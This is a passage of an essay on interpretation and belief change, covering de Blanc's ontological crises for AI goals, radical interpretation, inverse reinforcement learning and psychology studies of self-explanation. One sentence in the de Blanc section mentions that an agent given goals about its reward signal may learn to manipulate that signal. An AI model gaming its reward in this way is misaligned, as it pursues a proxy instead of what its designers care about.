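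| Explanation | Credence before the evidence | Probability of the postmark | Corrected credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cousin | 0.48 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Colleague | 0.32 | 0.1 | 0.20 |
| For the previous tenant | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| Something else | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.03 |

His credence in his cousin should fall from 0.48 to 0.30, although he has seen nothing new and already knew where the family lived. He is correcting the likelihood he gave to the catch-all rather than conditionalizing on new evidence, and he can do that only because he has thought of one of the possibilities it contained. An ideal agent would have used the right likelihood from the start, but to do so it would have had to consider the previous tenant.

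### A goal stated in an outdated model

In Karni and Vierø's model, an agent that discovers new outcomes still recognises the old ones and values them as before. A larger change of concepts may leave no old outcomes to value. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent understands temperature in terms of how atoms move, but then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function, which assigns a number to each state for how desirable it is, covers only the states of the old model, so the agent can't rank the states of the new one. It is in an ontological crisis and can't plan until it has carried its goal over to the new model.

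Designers could avoid the problem by giving the agent goals about its own inputs, such as a reward signal, because these stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory. Designers care about what the agent does to the world, and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate.

He proposes translating each state of the new model into the old one, so that the old utility function can evaluate it. The translation may be uncertain, in which case:

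value of a new state = Σ [probability that it corresponds to an old state × value of that old state]

To find a good translation, de Blanc also constructs one in the other direction and adjusts the two together. He translates a state of the new model into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back. The outcome should be as close as possible to the new model's prediction. The same should hold for a round trip that begins in the old model, and the two models should also predict the same observations for the agent. De Blanc measures each mismatch with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another, and looks for the translations that minimize the total.

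His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can move left or right, it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. A simple search program, which de Blanc ran ten times from random starting points, produced this translation as its best result:

| Place in the new model | Corresponding place in the old model |
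|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about 0.5 each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end gets a value of 1 and every other place gets 0, so the agent should still go to the right end. If it had wanted to stand in the second place instead, the new second place would get 1 and the middle of the corridor about 0.5.

The models don't match perfectly. In the new model, an agent that moves right from the middle is certain to reach the fourth place. But the middle corresponds to the old second or third place, from which a move right leads to the old third place or right end. Translating these results back into the new model gives the fourth place a probability of only 0.36 and the right end about 0.50. De Blanc's method finds the best available correspondence between the models, which may still be inaccurate.

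De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and doesn't claim to have solved the general problem. The method applies only to models with a finite number of states, and only if the agent's sensors and possible movements stay the same. It would take too much computation for large models. The search also found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, so the agent might settle on a poor one. The method therefore doesn't yet help the agent with the quantum model.

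Even the corridor example has a deeper difficulty. In the old model, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" describe the same place, but in the new model they describe the fifth and fourth places. The utility function gave the old place a value of 1 but doesn't record which description mattered. De Blanc considers the fourth place a less plausible choice, though not an absurd one. His method selects the fifth because it is the closest match in predictions and observations. An agent that cared about the distance from the left end would have had the same utility function, so the method would send it to the wrong place. The guest had a similar problem, because "Bob" and "a tenant" had also been equivalent until he thought of someone else.

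### Translating theories in logic

*Desiderata for the (Possible) General Theory of Interpretation* suggests that the concept of interpretation from model theory, which studies how formal languages relate to the structures they describe, might be relevant here. To interpret one theory in another, a logician chooses objects of the second theory to stand for the objects of the first, and defines the first theory's basic terms in the second theory's vocabulary. Every sentence of the first theory then has a translation, and the interpretation succeeds if every theorem of the first theory translates into a theorem of the second.

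The philosopher Paul Benacerraf showed how two such translations can disagree. Benacerraf (1965) imagines two boys, Ernie and Johnny, who learn set theory before they learn to count. Their teachers then tell them which sets the numbers are. For both boys, 0 is the empty set, ∅. For Ernie, the number after x is the set that contains x and all the members of x. For Johnny, it is the set that contains only x:

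| Number | Ernie's set | Johnny's set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ∅ | ∅ |
| 1 | {∅} | {∅} |
| 2 | {∅, {∅}} | {{∅}} |
| 3 | {∅, {∅}, {∅, {∅}}} | {{{∅}}} |

Both boys can prove every theorem of ordinary arithmetic, given suitable definitions of addition and multiplication. But they disagree about whether 1 is a member of 3. Ernie says it is, because his 3 contains 0, 1 and 2, while Johnny says it isn't, because his 3 contains only 2. Nothing in arithmetic determines which of them is right. Benacerraf concluded that numbers aren't sets, since any account that identifies 3 with a particular set gives it features that have nothing to do with how people use the word "three".

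An interpreter has to find an interpretation that fits a whole body of claims at once, as a reader does with the words of a sentence. She can then check whether it preserves what she already accepts. More than one interpretation may pass this test and still differ on questions that nobody had needed to ask before.

The model is less helpful for discovering new concepts, because the logician needs both theories before she can start translating. Translation also requires the old theorems to stay true, while an agent usually changes its model of the world because some of the old claims were false. Three steps from the left end always lead to the right end in the four-place corridor but not in the five-place one, so no exact translation can preserve both the steps and the ends. De Blanc's approximate matching is better suited to such cases.

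Even where exact translations exist, the definition provides no rule for choosing between them. In *Breaking the Tie* (2023), Avron and Grabmayr argue that Ernie's sets are the better choice, partly on the basis of mathematical practice. If they are right, there are reasons to prefer one translation beyond the requirement that the theorems stay true.

### Can credences settle the choice?

A Bayesian could treat the translations as rival hypotheses and give each a credence. Suppose a student gives 0.5 to Ernie's account and 0.5 to Johnny's. Both accounts imply the same arithmetic, so any result she learns about sums or primes is equally probable on either. She can conditionalize correctly on every such result, and her odds will never change. If Avron and Grabmayr's reasons are good, she should change her credences because of them. But if there is no fact about which sets the numbers are (philosophers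 call this indeterminacy), her 0.5 doesn't measure her ignorance of anything.

This is usually harmless, since the student can do all her arithmetic without deciding whether 1 is a member of 3. An agent with a goal can't always avoid this kind of question, because it has to stand somewhere in the corridor. Suppose the programmers wanted it at the right end because there is a charger on the wall there. Then one translation of the goal is correct, and the agent can be uncertain which. If it has a credence of 0.8 that they meant the right end, it should go there, or ask them first if asking is easy.

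But the programmers may have marked the fourth of four places as good without any reason that would apply to a longer corridor. The agent can still assign 0.8 to one translation and act on it. The 0.8 is then a weight the agent has chosen for one way of continuing its goal, rather than an estimate that could be too high or too low, and conditionalization can't determine which weight it should choose.

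So an agent's credences can leave open how to translate its old beliefs and goals into new concepts, though this is probably rarer than it first appears. Learning what a goal was for, or which differences the old concepts tracked, settles many apparent choices. A choice remains when the agent has relied on two descriptions that always coincided, its new concepts separate them, and nothing in its past beliefs or purposes favours either one. The agent can still apply whichever translation it adopts by updating, but it has no evidence from which to derive one.

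## Whether behaviour settles how to interpret another agent

An agent that wants to know what its programmers meant by a goal has to interpret them, using what they say and do. People interpret each other the same way. When Bob opens the fridge, looks inside and closes it, Alice may conclude that he wanted milk and thought there was some left. A Bayesian can treat Bob's beliefs and desires as hidden causes of his behaviour and infer them from it. Critics reply that many combinations of beliefs and desires fit any behaviour equally well, so Alice needs something besides Bob's behaviour to choose between them.

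### Inferring a mind from a walk to lunch

Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, tested a model they call the Bayesian theory of mind. In their main example, a student leaves his office to buy lunch from a food truck. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far spot. He walks past the Korean truck and around the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one. People who watch this judge that he likes Mexican food best and had thought the Mexican truck was in the far spot, although that truck never appears.

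An observer can work this out by elimination. Walking takes effort, so the student must have hoped for something better than Korean food, and it can't have been Lebanese food, because he turned away from it. The model does the same with probabilities. Suppose he begins with beliefs B₀ and desires D in a situation S, sees V, updates his beliefs to B₁ and then performs an action A. The observer calculates:

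P(B₀, B₁, D, V, S given A) ∝ P(B₀, D, S) × P(V given S) × P(B₁ given V and B₀) × P(A given B₁ and D)

The first term on the right is her prior. The others describe what he can see from where he stands, how he updates by Bayes' rule, and how he acts on the result. In the model, he usually chooses the action with the highest expected utility, with each step lowering utility slightly, but he sometimes chooses a worse one. Frank and Goodman assumed much the same about speakers choosing words.

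Sixteen people watched animations of such walks and rated how much the agent liked each truck and what it had believed about the far spot. In a second experiment, 176 people knew which foods the agent preferred but couldn't see the three food carts, and had to infer from its path where they stood. The table gives the correlations between people's average answers and the predictions of four models:

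| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Positions of hidden carts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Direction of movement only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The full model did best overall, but the cruder model based on movement predicted beliefs just as well. The movement model includes no mental states, though it needed ten fitted weights for the first experiment and 48 for the second. The full model's success with desires comes mostly from distinguishing seven broad types of scene. Within each type, people's ratings hardly varied, and the model's predictions had almost no correlation with them.

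These correlations measure agreement between the model and human observers. They can't show that the observers were right, because the agent was a moving triangle with no beliefs. Baker and colleagues also left out five of their 78 scenes because a rational agent wouldn't have behaved as the triangle did in them, and they suggest that people may overestimate how rational others are. The experiments are good evidence that people interpret simple movements by assuming the agent is roughly rational, but they can't justify that assumption. They also don't show whether people interpret in steps, for example by estimating the agent's desires from the whole path and then using them to work out what it had believed at the start.

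### Solving for belief and meaning together

The observers knew a lot before the student moved, including that he was hungry and would trust his eyes. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine imagined an interpreter who knows much less, a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any she knows. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. She is likely to translate this as "rabbit", but "attached rabbit part" fits the same occasions. She could point to an ear and then to a tail and ask whether they are the same gavagai. But she must first translate "same", and if she takes their word to mean "belongs to the same animal as", the answers still fit "attached rabbit part". Quine concluded that no translation is uniquely correct, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains.

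In 1973 Donald Davidson, a student of Quine's, extended the problem to beliefs under the name "radical interpretation". *A New Approach to Charity* quotes a passage in which his basic evidence is the sentences that a speaker accepts as true. A speaker accepts a sentence because of both what it means to him and what he believes. In one of Davidson's examples, a ketch sails past and a companion admires the "yawl". Both kinds of boat have two masts, but in different positions. The companion may have misjudged the position of a mast, or he may have seen it correctly and use the word "yawl" for ketches. An interpreter who knew either his beliefs or what he means could work out the other, but she starts without knowing either.

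Davidson's solution was the principle of charity, on which the interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* distinguishes these assumptions as coherence and correspondence. Neil Wilson, who named the principle in the late 1950s, imagined a man who says, among other things, that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and married Boadicea. Two of these statements are true if "Caesar" is his name for Julius Caesar, but only one is if it is his name for Prasutagus, Boadicea's husband, so a charitable interpreter chooses Julius Caesar. But the principle doesn't help with "gavagai", because the speakers are right on either translation.

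David Lewis wanted a fuller list of constraints. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) supposes that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how he would behave in other circumstances, and asks how these facts determine what he believes, wants and means. He proposes six principles:

| Principle | What it requires of an interpretation |
|---|---|
| Charity | Karl believes and wants roughly what we would in his place, given his life history |
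| Rationalization | His beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does |
| Truthfulness | He normally tries to speak the truth in his language and expects others to do the same |
| Generativity | Finite and fairly simple rules give the meanings of his sentences |
| Manifestation | What he is disposed to say normally reveals his beliefs |
| Triangle | His beliefs and desires are the same whether we state them in his language or in ours |

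Lewis preferred to begin with the first two principles, which yield Karl's beliefs and desires from his behaviour and history, and to work out Karl's language afterwards. He accepted that there might be no interpretation that satisfied all six principles perfectly. But he held, as an article of faith, that if two very different interpretations did satisfy them all, that would only prove we had not yet found all the constraints. In *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, Lewis (1983) added one further source of evidence, conceding that he had stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way", as if Karl were the only one of his kind.

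### Wanting tea or avoiding it

In inverse reinforcement learning, a simpler form of the problem, computer scientists try to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many reward functions fit the same behaviour even if the agent is perfectly rational. Suppose a woman always takes tea when offered tea or coffee. Her rewards could be 1 for tea and 0 for coffee, or 10 and 9. They could even be 0 for both, since someone who doesn't care which she gets makes no mistake by always taking tea.

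Some of this ambiguity is harmless, because adding a constant to every reward, or multiplying them all by a positive number, doesn't change what she prefers. An interpreter can also learn more by watching her in other situations, for instance when tea costs extra. To exclude rewards like 0 for both, Ng and Russell looked for the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

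These remedies assume that the woman is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, because people make systematic mistakes. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into choices and includes all of the person's biases. A pair (p, R) fits if the planner, given those rewards, produces exactly the observed behaviour.

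For every planner and reward function that together fit an agent's behaviour, there is an opposite pair that also fits. If tea has a reward of 1, coffee has a reward of 0, and the woman chooses the option with the higher reward, she takes tea. She also takes tea if tea has a reward of −1, coffee has a reward of 0, and she chooses the option with the *lower* reward. In general, if −p is the planner that treats every reward function as p would treat its negative, then −p given −R does whatever p does given R. The two readings predict the same choice in every situation, but a host who wants to please her should bring tea if the first is right and coffee if the second is.

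Preferring the simpler reading doesn't work here, because a pair and its mirror image are about equally simple. For example, an instruction to pick the lowest number is no longer than an instruction to pick the highest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Adding a short instruction to reverse both signs turns any pair into its mirror image, so their lengths are nearly the same. On the usual version of a simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves the probability, so a difference of a few bits would slightly favour one of them, but not necessarily the right one.

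Simplicity may even favour bad readings over sensible ones. Suppose a man orders an apple if he chooses his dessert in the morning, but takes cake if he chooses from the trolley after lunch. At least four readings fit:

| Reading | What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Apples | Orders what he wants in the morning, but always takes cake from the trolley |
| Mirror image | Cake | Orders what he doesn't want in the morning, but always takes cake from the trolley |
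| Fully rational | An apple in the morning, cake from the trolley | Always takes what he wants |
| Indifferent | Nothing | Follows a rule: apple in the morning, cake from the trolley |

A reading that fits his behaviour is enough to work out that behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the behaviour's shortest description. The last two readings are hardly longer than that, because they only restate what he does and attach a trivial planner or reward. A sensible reading of a real person also has to specify where he goes wrong and by how much. For example, irrelevant numbers influence how much people will pay for things, more so for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but don't prove, that these details make the sensible reading longer than the other two.

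They admit that program lengths depend on the programming language. One could design a language in which a single symbol stands for the sensible reading. Their results hold only for languages that can briefly express operations such as reversing a sign, which is a mild restriction. An interpreter would also need to know which reading was sensible before she could choose a language that favours it.

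### Asking, and looking inside

Watching the woman for longer won't rule out the mirror image, since Armstrong and Mindermann already assume the interpreter knows what she would do in every situation. Asking her won't either. If she says "I'd like tea", someone who accepts the mirror image can treat the remark as another action she takes because it makes coffee less likely. To take it as a sincere report, the interpreter needs something like Lewis's principle of truthfulness.

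An interpreter may do better by examining how the person reaches a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house. Only four tens would beat her, which is improbable, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice stays in the game. Two different processes could lead to this choice. She may want Bob's money, in which case she estimates her chances of winning from the cards and stays in if they are above one half. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, in which case she estimates her chances from his behaviour and stays in if they are below one half.

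If Alice were a computer program, an interpreter could read the code and see which procedure she follows. This works only if the variable called "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, and a brain has no named variables.

Even complete knowledge of a machine's mechanism can leave several interpretations open, as Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) showed in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*. They treat an interpretation as a map from a machine's internal states to credences, which must change by Bayes' rule as inputs arrive. One of their machines stores only how many more times it has received one kind of input than another. Suppose it counts up by one when a coin lands heads and down by one when it lands tails. An observer can interpret it as working out whether the coin lands heads two thirds or one third of the time. If zero stands for even odds, each head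 doubles the odds in favour of two thirds, so a count of 2 means odds of 4 to 1. She can also interpret it as deciding between three quarters and one quarter, in which case each head triples the odds and the same count means 9 to 1. Both interpretations remain consistent with Bayes' rule however many times the coin is tossed. Virgo and colleagues allow that something outside the machine, such as its designer's intention, might favour one of them.

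### Is charity a prior?

People routinely agree about what others want and when they are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude from this that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they haven't learned from observing behaviour. They call these normative assumptions, and also describe them as shared priors. If charity consists of such assumptions, a Bayesian can include it in the prior. An interpreter who begins with odds of a million to one against the mirror image will keep those odds whatever the agent does, because each action is as probable under one reading as under the other.

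Charity seems to work this way in ordinary cases. Suppose there is a 0.1 probability that Davidson's companion uses "yawl" for ketches, and that if he doesn't, he would mistake a ketch for a yawl 5% of the time in clear weather and 50% of the time in fog. If he calls a ketch a yawl in clear weather, the probability that he uses the word differently rises to 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05), or 0.69. In fog, it rises only to 0.18, so he has more likely made a mistake. The charitable assumption is the 5% figure, which an interpreter can revise in light of evidence, as with any prior.

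Davidson would ask where the 5% comes from. The interpreter may have learned it by observing other sailors, but with each of them she had to decide whether he had made a mistake or meant something different. If she had assumed from the start that people are usually wrong about what is in front of them, she could have given their words other meanings that made her observations fit that assumption. A Bayesian can accept this, since nobody learns their first priors from evidence. Davidson and the Bayesian disagree about whether the uncharitable hypothesis could be true.

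Davidson thought that, in the extreme case, behaviour doesn't settle how to interpret another agent. According to *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation*, he advised us to treat beliefs as "constructs" of our theories of interpretation and action, which help us understand behaviour. If someone's supposed beliefs were nearly all false and inconsistent, attributing them would explain nothing, and we would have no reason to call them beliefs. Siantonas (2023), in *Knowledge and Content*, describes a broader tradition called interpretationism, on which an agent's thoughts have the meanings assigned by the interpretation that makes the most sense of the agent. On this view, charity is part of what makes an interpretation correct, rather than an estimate of how often people are rational.

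The tea drinker shows why this is plausible. On the mirror-image interpretation, she wants coffee, but she never chooses it, asks for it or looks pleased to get it. Nothing she could do would count as trying to get it, so it is hard to see in what sense she wants it. A person with a compulsion may take tea while wanting coffee, but then other facts reveal the desire, such as her regret or what she does once the compulsion has passed. The mirror image reverses the significance of all these facts at once. Someone who thinks that a desire is a private feeling with no necessary connection to behaviour could still accept the mirror image as a real possibility, but on most other accounts of desire it misdescribes a woman who wants tea.

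So an interpreter probably doesn't need to give a low credence to the hypothesis of wholesale irrationality. With partial irrationality, however, she needs a prior about how people choose, and she may get it wrong. The man with the dessert trolley could be weak-willed or could simply like cake after lunch, and either makes sense as a description of a person.

Philosophers also disagree about what the constitutive form of charity requires. Siantonas reports that Robert Williams would interpret agents as being as rational as possible, while Timothy Williamson would interpret them as knowing as much as possible. Siantonas prefers to interpret them as having the best dispositions for gaining knowledge. Suppose a traveller could be following either the timetable boards at a station or the staff's conversations. On Siantonas's view, the better interpretation is that he follows the boards, because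 this habit generally leads to more knowledge, even if the boards are sometimes wrong. All three proposals rule out the tea drinker's mirror image, but they can differ over harder cases. A Bayesian can build any of them into a prior, and the probability rules don't favour one over another.

### Taking a system as an agent

Daniel Dennett's account of belief starts from the intentional stance, which means treating a system as a rational agent with certain beliefs and desires and predicting that it will act accordingly. A person can predict a chess program's next move this way without knowing anything about its code. One can also say that a thermostat wants the room at 20 degrees and believes it is colder, but this adds little to knowing how the thermostat works. Dennett thought the stance was much more useful for some systems than for others.

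McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, worked out the case without this requirement of usefulness. In their setup, an observer knows how a system would respond to any series of inputs. She attributes to it a believed environment and a goal, under which some event may count as success. The attribution is permissible if the system's behaviour would give it the highest possible probability of succeeding at least once in that environment. The believed environment need not resemble the system's actual one.

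Every system then has some permissible interpretation, because the observer can assume that its chance of success is the same whatever it does, which makes any behaviour optimal. For a deterministic system, which always responds in the same way to the same inputs, the observer can also find an interpretation that makes its behaviour the *only* optimal behaviour. For example, the observer can say that the thermostat believes it will have no chance of success unless it switches on and off exactly as it does. A system that behaves randomly can't be uniquely optimal, because each of the deterministic patterns it mixes would do just as well. McGregor and colleagues note that their result challenges anyone who hopes to identify agents by some special feature of their behaviour.

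Behaviour also doesn't settle how an agent updates. In one of their examples, a system succeeds immediately with probability 0.9 and enters environment X. Otherwise it fails and enters environment Y. It can't tell which has happened. In X it must do A to succeed again, and in Y it must do B to succeed for the first time. If these actions always work, its probability of succeeding at least once is 0.9 if it does A and 1 if it does B, so an optimal system does B.

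An observer can explain this in two ways. She can say that the system updates on its inputs in the ordinary way, has a credence of 0.9 that it is in X, and knows there is nothing left to gain there. Or she can say that it still wants to succeed and always updates as if it had not succeeded yet, which makes it certain that it is in Y. McGregor and colleagues call this second rule value-laden filtering. So even if every agent updates by some form of conditionalization, an observer can't always tell from an agent's behaviour what it conditionalizes on. She has to choose the agent's beliefs and goal together, as Davidson's interpreter has to choose beliefs and meanings together.

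McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework doesn't rank the permissible interpretations. They doubt that it would often be useful to explain a real agent by saying that it thinks any deviation would be fatal, and they suspect that limits on memory and computation may help identify better explanations. Dennett's test of usefulness would exclude that interpretation, because an observer must list everything the system does before stating it, so it predicts nothing the observer didn't already know.

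Usefulness is also a limited test. In the discussion of jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021), Rohin Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of the human concept of agency but asks why it should predict a system's behaviour. Predictions that succeed in familiar circumstances may fail in new ones. Jbkjr agrees that an observer needs further assumptions about how the system works to rely on such predictions. The mechanism therefore matters, although the counter shows that it may not be enough.

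Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, try to identify something about agents that doesn't depend on the observer. They distinguish the variables an observer uses to describe a system from those the system itself generates, which then constrain its parts. They characterize agency by two gaps, one between what the system anticipates and what happens to it, and one between its own dynamics and the observer's model. In their example, the bacterium *E. coli* suppresses its genes for respiration when the temperature rises, because in its usual surroundings warmth comes before a lack of oxygen. When this correlation is reversed, the bacteria can evolve a weaker response.

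This is useful evidence for an interpreter, because it suggests that the bacterium responds to warmth as a sign of low oxygen. An observer who recorded only how one bacterium reacts to heat could not have learned this. But Horibe and Suzuki offer a conceptual framework rather than a test, and an observer still has to decide which of a system's variables count as anticipations. Evolutionary history is also a less reliable guide to what people want because, as Armstrong and Mindermann point out, human goals are not the same as what evolution selects for. A taste for sugar may have helped the man's ancestors survive, but that doesn't settle whether he wants the cake or is giving in to temptation.

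## Whether interpreting oneself reports or changes what one wants

The man who orders an apple in the morning but takes cake from the trolley after lunch may himself wonder whether he likes cake or keeps giving in to temptation. If there is already a fact about what he wants, his interpretation only reports it, rightly or wrongly. A Bayesian can then treat his interpretation as ordinary updating on his feelings and past choices.

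But suppose he concludes that he simply likes cake. He may stop ordering in the morning, eat the cake without guilt and start looking forward to it. His conclusion would then be true partly because he reached it. The usual rules of updating assume that an agent's confidence in a proposition doesn't affect whether it is true. The man may not be able to rely on that assumption, although a waiter who guesses what he wants without telling him can.

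### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their choices and judgements. When asked why they did something, they often rely on general theories about what causes what, much as they would to explain a stranger's behaviour. In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a row and said which was the best quality. They chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave the stockings' position as a reason, and when the experimenters suggested it, almost everyone denied that it had made a difference.

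The stocking study shows that people can overlook a cause. Another study gives more evidence about where their explanations come from. 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. The experimenters removed a passage about the baby's messy crib from some students' copies, and this made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86% of those who had read the passage said that it had increased the impact. Students who saw it only afterwards predicted much the same effect. Because reading the passage as part of the scene made so little difference to the students' answers, those who had done so probably didn't reach theirs by introspection.

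Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong, so their studies can't show how often people are wrong in general. They also accept that people often explain themselves correctly when the real cause is obvious and plausible. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target of introspection. A shopper might know that she compared the stockings and that the last pair seemed best, without knowing why it did. This objection is reasonable, and it leaves people with some direct knowledge of what they prefer, even if they have to guess at the reasons.

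The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga studied people whose surgeons had treated their epilepsy by cutting the main connection between the brain's two hemispheres. In most of these patients, only the left hemisphere can speak, and each hemisphere controls the opposite hand. *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) describes a test by Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux in which a patient's left hemisphere saw a bird's foot and his right hemisphere saw a snowstorm. He then picked matching pictures, a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. When they asked him why he had picked the shovel, he answered at once that it was for cleaning out a chicken shed. *A little history goes a long way* recounts another test, in which the experimenters showed the command "stand up" to a patient's right hemisphere. He stood up and explained, "Oh, I needed to stretch."

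Gazzaniga called the source of these stories "the interpreter" and thinks healthy people have one too. The evidence comes from a small number of patients, and he warns against generalising even from one of them to another. Still, the stories are fairly good inferences. An onlooker who knew about the bird's foot but not the snow might also have guessed that the shovel was for a chicken shed. The patient's mistake was to be sure of the guess, like the people in the missile experiment who stopped being uncertain about who had launched the missile.

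Healthy people can make a similar mistake. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked them which face in each pair they found more attractive. After three of the choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had not chosen and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26% even counting participants who mentioned a swap afterwards. They noticed swaps no more often when the two faces looked very different. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between the reasons people gave for the swapped photographs and the reasons they gave for their real choices.

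Some participants praised features found only in the face they had rejected, so they can't have been remembering why they chose. Johansson and colleagues raise the radical possibility that people usually invent their explanations of real choices too. But their own data give a reason to doubt this. Other participants gave reasons that fitted only the face they had originally picked, such as a woman's smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn. People may also know more about what they care about than about a slight preference between two strangers' faces.

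### When the explanation sticks

These experiments concern how people explain what they did. The psychologist Daryl Bem's self-perception theory proposes that people learn their attitudes in the same way, by observing their own behaviour and its circumstances, especially when their feelings are weak or unclear. By itself, the theory describes how people form reports about themselves. Whether a report also changes anything depends on what they do next.

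Nisbett and Wilson discuss a 1967 experiment by Stuart Valins and Alice Ray in which people who were afraid of snakes watched slides of snakes while listening to what they thought was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up before electric shocks but never for the snakes. Afterwards these people went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who had heard the same sounds but knew that they meant nothing. The natural explanation is that they inferred that snakes didn't frighten them much. But when asked how frightened of snakes they were, they gave answers that showed no sign of this inference. Most of the similar studies that Nisbett and Wilson reviewed also found changes in behaviour or bodily responses without a significant change in what people said about themselves. If an interpretation caused the new behaviour, people often couldn't state it.

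In a 1970 study, Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. This changed many of their opinions, but when asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new ones. They thought they were reporting what they had believed all along. So a person's sense that he has discovered what he wants is poor evidence that he wanted it before.

A more direct test is to give people a false belief about their own opinions and see whether the opinions follow. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people in Sweden to mark on a tablet, from 0 to 100, how far they agreed with 12 political proposals. The participants then went over four of their answers with an experimenter. The tablet had secretly moved two of these to the opposite side of the scale. Half of the participants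 only read their answers aloud and said what they meant, while the others also explained their reasons. Anyone who noticed a wrong answer could change it, but participants let 52% of the altered answers stand. They rated the same proposals again a few minutes later and after about a week. The table shows how many of these ratings had crossed to the other side of the scale from the original answer:

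| Original answer | Minutes later | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Altered, and the participant accepted it | 73% | 41% |
| Altered, and the participant corrected it | 10% | 10% |
| Not altered | 11% | 12% |

The first row exaggerates the effect of the false belief, because people were more likely to accept a change to an opinion they had held with less confidence. It is fairer to compare all the altered answers with all the unaltered ones, because the answers to alter were picked at random. By this measure, altering an answer moved people's ratings about 13 points towards the altered side at first, and about 5 points after a week. The shift is modest, but it came from a single conversation about an opinion the person had never held.

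Strandberg and colleagues also report that accepted answers shifted almost 10 points further when people had given reasons for them. This finding is less secure because people who gave reasons corrected more of the altered answers (53%, against 44% in the other group), so the accepted answers in the two groups may not be comparable. Giving reasons also had no significant effect when all of the altered answers were counted. A second experiment with 232 people reproduced the main findings.

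The best-known evidence that people adjust their attitudes to their behaviour has held up less well. In studies of "induced compliance", people write an essay against their own view. Researchers remind some of them that they are free to refuse, and simply instruct the others to write. Earlier studies typically found that those who felt free came to agree more with what they had written. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, they do this to relieve the discomfort of having acted against their beliefs without a good excuse. According to Bem, they ask themselves why they would freely write such a thing, and conclude that they must partly agree with it.

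Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, repeated the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. The study they based it on had only ten people in each group. Students who had a choice about writing in favour of higher tuition fees changed their attitudes no more than students who had no choice. This result counts against both Festinger's theory and Bem's, which predict a difference. The students who argued for higher fees did end up with different attitudes from students who wrote about something neutral, but they may have persuaded themselves by thinking of arguments and finding some of them good. That would be ordinary updating on arguments, which doesn't require interpreting oneself. The Swedish results are harder to explain this way, because ratings also shifted among people who had accepted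 a false answer without giving any reasons for it.

### Why people might adopt their own explanations

The psychologist Fiery Cushman argued in *Rationalization is Rational* (2020) that it can be useful to make up a reason for what one did and then adopt it. Much of what people do comes from instinct, habit and social norms, which don't work by weighing beliefs and desires. But these influences often contain useful information, because evolution, experience or other people shaped them. By asking which beliefs and desires *would* have made an action sensible, a person can extract that information, in the form of what Cushman calls a useful fiction, and use it in deliberate planning.

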